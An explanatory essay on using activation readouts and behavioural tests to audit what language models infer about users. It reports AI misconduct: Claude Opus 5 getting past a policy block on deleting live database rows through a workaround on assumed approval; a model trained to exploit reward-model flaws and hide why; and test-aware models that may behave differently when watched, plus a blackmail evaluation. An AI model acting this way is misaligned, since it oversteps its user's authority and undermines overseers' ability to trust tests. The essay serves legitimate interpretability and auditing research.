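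One test checks whether Claude will blackmail an engineer after learning that he is going to replace it and that he is having an affair. In one run, Claude chose not to, and its reasoning never mentioned a test, but the NLA's descriptions included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

To measure how often this happens, the researchers picked 50 random tokens from Claude's replies in each transcript and had the NLA describe the activation at each one. Another model then judged whether each description referred to a test. The researchers counted a transcript as test-aware if the model flagged at least one of its 50 descriptions. Two researchers also judged 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the model on 97%.

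Claude's belief can't be observed directly, so the researchers varied the conditions in three ways that should make suspicion more or less likely and checked whether the readings changed accordingly.

Anthropic first compared 16 sets of tests, seven of safe behaviour and nine of ability, with real use. The NLA marked more than 5% of transcripts as test-aware on ten of the 16, and on seven of those ten Claude never mentioned a test. The NLA marked 16% of transcripts in a test of destructive actions while coding, 26% of problems in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and under 1% of real conversations on claude.ai. It also marked two of 50 internal coding sessions (4%), but both were false alarms in which people were discussing how to design evaluations.

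Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat this 4% as an approximate noise floor, but two cases in 50 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. A set of tests with 6% of its transcripts marked may therefore be no different from ordinary coding, whereas 26% is much harder to attribute to noise. Marking a transcript on the strength of one token in 50 also magnifies small errors. If the judge wrongly accepts a description with probability *q*, and the errors are independent, the share of transcripts marked by mistake is

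1 − (1 − *q*)⁵⁰.

An error rate of 0.08% per token is enough to make this 4%.

Next, the researchers steered Claude by adding or subtracting a direction in its activations while it worked. This direction was the difference between Claude's activations on a prompt that announced a test and on a matched prompt that did not. Adding it raised the readings on all six sets of tests they tried, and subtracting it lowered them.

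In a final experiment, Claude rewrote the prompts in 11 test sets to sound more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound and wanted help identifying it. The readings fell or stayed the same on all 11 sets, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

All three results are consistent with the NLA reading Claude's suspicion that it is being tested, but they have other possible explanations. Benchmark questions are recognisable from their text, and rewritten ones are less so, so a classifier given only the transcripts might produce the same pattern. The steering result is harder to explain by the prompt's appearance, but the researchers had added a direction associated with testing to the activations that the NLA then described. This result shows that the NLA can detect the idea of a test, but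 not necessarily that Claude believes it is in one. One of the descriptions they counted as showing awareness only called the text "Consistent with swebench task format", and Claude could recognise that format without believing it was being tested.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the readings are relative and not calibrated, so a rate of 20% doesn't mean Claude believes it is being tested 20% of the time. In the blackmail test, Claude mentioned its suspicion more often than the NLA detected it, partly because the NLA readings covered only 50 tokens of a reply thousands of tokens long. The same limit would apply to user attributes. If an NLA mentioned low income in 8% of conversations from one region and 4% from another, an auditor could report that such mentions were twice as common in the first region, but not how many users the model judged to have low incomes.

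### An auditor that did not know what to look for

In the test-awareness study, the researchers had decided in advance what to look for. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether an NLA could help an auditor find something unexpected. The audited model was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier researchers had trained to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly. It was first trained on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. It then learned to act on 47 of them, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal why.

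The auditor was another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could talk to the target and study it with various tools. It succeeded if its report established that the target knew about these flaws in reward models. Without access to the training data, it succeeded between 12% and 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time with other tools, according to Anthropic. When it could search the collection that contained the invented documents, searching alone worked well and adding the NLA didn't help. The NLA also didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits the auditor found. It mainly helped the auditor connect a habit to its cause.

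The NLA also had the advantage of starting as a copy of the target, so its own weights held some knowledge of the fictional study. When a description named that study, the verbalizer might have drawn on this knowledge rather than on the activation. An auditor looking for a hidden motive can accept this because the target has the same knowledge, but it is a problem for an auditor who wants to know what the model inferred about a user in one particular conversation.

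The experiment shows little about user inferences because the target had the same motive in every conversation, much as the secret-keeping models assumed the same gender for every user. The auditor's method may still be useful. In a typical successful run, the auditor first got the target to show an odd habit, then read the target's activations throughout the reply. An engineer could do the same with the answer about Hawaii, once somebody had noticed it was wrong.

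Such an audit could also fail because of the choice of layer. An NLA that read activations just before the middle of the network mentioned reward models, but NLAs that read them two-thirds of the way through did not. An auditor who had only the later readings might have concluded that there was nothing to find.

### Guesses about users in later audits

Anthropic publishes a system card, a long report on testing, with each major model. Its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 describes the most extensive use of readouts up to that point. During most of the later stage of training, when the model learns to act as an assistant, Anthropic ran probes on every transcript. Claude sorted the highest-scoring transcripts, and a Claude-based investigator with an NLA then looked for places where the activations seemed inconsistent with the model's stated reasoning.

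One such case involves a guess about a user. A writer working with Mythos 5 became furious about errors in its drafts, swore at it, and said they would shake it if it were real. In its visible reasoning, the model was charitable and called the complaints "legitimate craft criticisms". The NLA's descriptions at the same tokens included "a user is being manipulative/abusive toward an AI assistant". Neither the writer nor the model had used words like "abusive" or "manipulative".

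This looks like a silent inference, but many people would call those messages abusive, so the verbalizer might have produced that description itself from traces of the text. Anthropic says in the same card that it doesn't treat NLA descriptions as reliable readouts of the model's internal thoughts. A researcher could test whether the model made the inference by asking it to write a short description of its collaborator for a colleague and checking whether it mentions abuse.

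The July card for Claude Opus 5 reports a guess with more obvious consequences. The model tried to delete rows from a company's live database, and a policy blocked it. Its reasoning considered two options, using a workaround or leaving the deletion to the user, and it went ahead with the workaround without asking. The NLA's descriptions from just before it acted suggested that the model assumed the user had already approved the deletion, which was false. Anthropic lists this as one of several recurring patterns, along with silently treating a user or an instruction as manipulative. Most of the manipulation cases come from staged audits, where the suspicion may well have been correct.

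Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, again reports approval that users never gave. It also describes a long simulation in which a user became heavily dependent on the model over many months. The model behaved well, declining to make major decisions for the user and repeatedly suggesting friends, family and a therapist. The NLA's descriptions included "a self-contained synthetic conversation being evaluated". If the model did guess this, it was right, because the user was simulated. The danger is that good behaviour in such a test might depend on the guess, and the readings can't show whether it did.

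These examples cover users' intentions, their consent and whether they are real, but not their gender, age, nationality or income. In June, Anthropic named four areas for its probes: dishonesty, reward hacking (gaming the scoring of a task), emotions and awareness of being tested.

The way Anthropic selects transcripts would also make unequal treatment hard to find. The investigator mostly receives transcripts that other monitoring has already flagged as concerning. Chen and colleagues' chatbot, for example, said there were no direct flights to Hawaii, which was a polite and plausible answer. It looks suspicious only when compared with the answer for a user the model took to be richer, so monitoring that examines one conversation at a time would probably miss it.

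Outsiders have little opportunity to check these readings because the company keeps the activations. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* examined how transparent and verifiable the company's reporting was, but did not evaluate the models directly.

### When the belief is rare

Even an accurate readout produces mostly false alarms when it looks for something uncommon. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that a model believes 2% of its users to be seriously ill. A readout detects this belief in 95% of the conversations where the model holds it, and correctly finds nothing in 95% of the others. In 10,000 conversations, the results would be:

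| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model holds the belief | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Model does not hold it | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 680 | 9,320 | 10,000 |

Only 190 of the 680 flags are right, which is about 28%. In general, if *p* is the share of users about whom the model holds the belief, *s* the share of those cases that the readout flags, and *f* the share of other cases that it flags by mistake, then

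P(belief | flag) = *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

*f* would have to fall from 5% to about 0.2% for 90% of the flags to be correct. Checking each flag with a second readout of the same accuracy would raise the share of correct flags to 88%, but only if the two readouts' errors were independent. Two readouts that both respond to the word "hospital" would tend to be wrong about the same people.

Software that removed the belief whenever the readout flagged it would intervene 680 times, including 490 times when the model didn't hold the belief. Some of those 490 interventions would change nothing, but others might make the answer worse, for instance by removing a general idea of illness when the user was asking about a relative's treatment.

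An auditor who needs only the total is in a better position. The readout flags 6.8% of conversations, and if its error rates are known, the true share is

*p* = (observed rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*) = (6.8% − 5%) / (95% − 5%) = 2%.

The same correction isn't possible for the readings of test awareness, because nobody knows how often the NLA misses a suspicion that Claude has.

The correction also fails if the auditor wrongly assumes that error rates are the same across groups. Suppose the model infers illness in 2% of men and 2% of women, but the readout's false alarm rate is 3% for men and 7% for women. The readout would flag about 4.8% of the men and 8.8% of the women, so the model would appear to infer illness almost twice as often in women as in men. Such differences are realistic, since TalkTuner's readings were noticeably less accurate for women than for men.

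### What a credible audit needs

To test whether a chatbot gives worse travel advice to users it infers are poor, an auditor needs either access to the model's activations or a provider willing to run the readout on conversations the auditor chooses. The activations should also come from the version that people use. Anthropic took its readings for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 from early versions of those models, and a model's guesses about users may appear or disappear between training and release.

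An auditor needs a baseline for how much can be inferred from a conversation's wording alone. A text classifier can provide it if it is trained on the same examples as the readout and run on the same conversations. Without this baseline, a reading of "poor" may reflect only that the user mentioned a payday loan.

The readout also has to match the model's revealed belief. To check this, the auditor could copy each conversation, ask the model in the copy to recommend a hotel for the weekend, and see what budget the recommendation assumes. The readout should be compared with that budget rather than the user's real income. Asking in a copy keeps the extra question from influencing the answer being audited.

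A steering check tests whether the model's guess about the user affects its answers. The auditor leaves the user's words unchanged, shifts the model's internal representation of the user from "poor" to "rich", and sees whether the direct flights reappear. They should not reappear when the auditor steers by the same amount in a random direction. Answers unrelated to money should also stay the same, because an edit that changes every answer is weak evidence about the effect of income.

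Finally, the audit has to report false alarms and misses separately for each group it compares. This requires enough conversations from each group, including those in which the model makes no guess. Many tests in this field leave out conversations without a guess. For instance, Choi and colleagues kept only the training examples where the model's answers clearly revealed a belief.

Few studies combine even three of these checks. Choi and colleagues tested their decoders against revealed beliefs and by steering, but did not compare the decoders with a similarly trained model that saw only the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had full access to Claude and varied its suspicion in three ways, but their measure of test awareness has no wording floor. They also checked whether steering test awareness changed the readings, whereas an audit of unequal treatment would have to check whether steering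 changed the answers.

### Whether behavioural tests are enough

An auditor could also compare the model's answers without reading its activations. Transluce's *Foundation Models for Oversight* says an overseer should be able to ask, among other things, whether a model treats users differently once it has inferred something about their identity, and it turns this question into a short computer program.

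The program has a language model write pairs of conversations, *A* and *B*, with incidental cues that suggest, for example, an AI engineer in *A* and a journalist in *B*. Both then continue with the same neutral request. The program measures how far the revealed belief shifts,

Δ = average of [*R*(*A*) − *R*(*B*)],

where *R* is the probability, according to a judge, that the model's answers to follow-up questions assume an engineer. A second judge compares the two replies to the neutral request for some characteristic, such as how cautious they are. The experiment counts as a success if Δ exceeds 0.7 and the judge's score for the difference between the replies exceeds 0.4.

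This program doesn't require activations, so an outsider could run it on a commercial chatbot. Transluce proposes training an oversight model on the results of about 100,000 such programs, each run on about 10,000 inputs. The model would learn to predict which kinds of conversation lead to unequal treatment, and people could check its predictions by running the code. Transluce doesn't report results from such a model.

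A search of this kind finds examples of unequal treatment but doesn't show how common they are. If it tries enough combinations, some will pass the thresholds by luck, so an auditor should retest any that pass on new conversations. The cues could also affect both the chatbot's assumption about the user and its response, without the assumption causing the response. For example, the mention of a leaked document might lead a chatbot to assume that the user is a journalist and, separately, to write more cautiously.

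The strongest reason to prefer behavioural tests is that they measure a model's answers, which are what affect people. If the answers don't differ between groups, a guess about the user in the activations has not made the service less fair, though it may still matter for privacy. Behavioural tests also use less compute. Reading 50 activations with an NLA takes about 25,000 tokens per transcript, while a paired test takes two answers and a judge. Researchers also have to check readouts against revealed beliefs, which are themselves a behavioural measure.

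A behavioural test covers only the cues that somebody thought to vary, which is one argument for readouts. Williams and colleagues' chatbot passed standard tests because those tests didn't contain the cues that triggered its harmful behaviour. A readout could in principle reveal such triggers, but only if it covers the right attribute. In one version, that attribute was the user's favourite colour, which an NLA might have mentioned without indicating that it mattered.

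Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. The UK's AI Security Institute, whose findings Anthropic reproduces in the July card, ran Opus 5 through simulated work on AI safety research. In one evaluation, the model mentioned that it might be in a test in 9.8% of runs. But when the institute showed it pairs of real conversations and synthetic copies, it correctly told them apart 95% of the time. The institute concluded that it could not be confident that good behaviour in its tests would carry over to real use.

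This objection is weaker for fairness tests than for blackmail tests. In a paired test, each copy of the model sees only one of the two conversations, and an ordinary question about flights gives little sign of a test. Eloundou and colleagues used real user messages, which are even harder to recognize as a test. The 95% also measures what the model can infer when asked, while a fairness test depends on what it infers without being asked.

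Fraser-Taliente and colleagues draw the same distinction when they explain why they prefer an NLA to asking Claude afterwards whether a transcript came from a test. Asking lets the model combine cues that it had not combined while answering, and it relies on an honest reply. Both problems also apply to asking a chatbot about a user's income, but not to comparing the travel advice that two users get. They are therefore reasons to use readouts instead of direct questions, but not instead of paired tests.

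Readouts are most useful after a behavioural test has found a difference in a model's answers. For example, a developer may know that users who write in a certain dialect get worse answers, but not whether the model misunderstands their requests, infers that they are less educated, or imitates their style. Each cause would need a different remedy. If a readout suggests one of them, the developer can test it by steering the model or changing the conversation, and an occasional wrong reading only wastes an experiment. A test for unequal treatment should rely mainly on comparing answers, because a difference there needs explaining whatever the readings are. If only the readings differ, that is weak evidence of unfairness.

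### Whether the law requires any of this

The laws that now require AI developers to assess their most capable models are mainly about large-scale harm. Anthropic's September card lists California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI among the rules covered by its compliance framework for "systemic" risks. The California law is about catastrophes such as mass deaths. The European code also includes harmful manipulation, so it might cover a model that profiled its users to manipulate them on a large scale. Neither would require a company to check whether its chatbot guesses users' incomes and gives some of them worse travel advice.

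The GDPR requires a company to assess the impact of certain high-risk processing of personal data before it begins, including extensive automated profiling that leads to decisions with significant effects on people. A bank that used a chatbot to help decide on loans would probably have to consider what the chatbot infers about applicants. A wrong answer about flights is unlikely to count as such a decision. The company does the assessment itself, and the law doesn't say that the assessment has to examine the model's activations.

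Employers in New York City that use certain automated tools to screen job candidates must obtain an independent bias audit every year. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. If a hiring tool silently inferred applicants' race from their writing and gave some of them lower scores as a result, the audit could reveal the difference in selection rates without anyone reading the inference, but it would not show the employer which inference had caused the difference.
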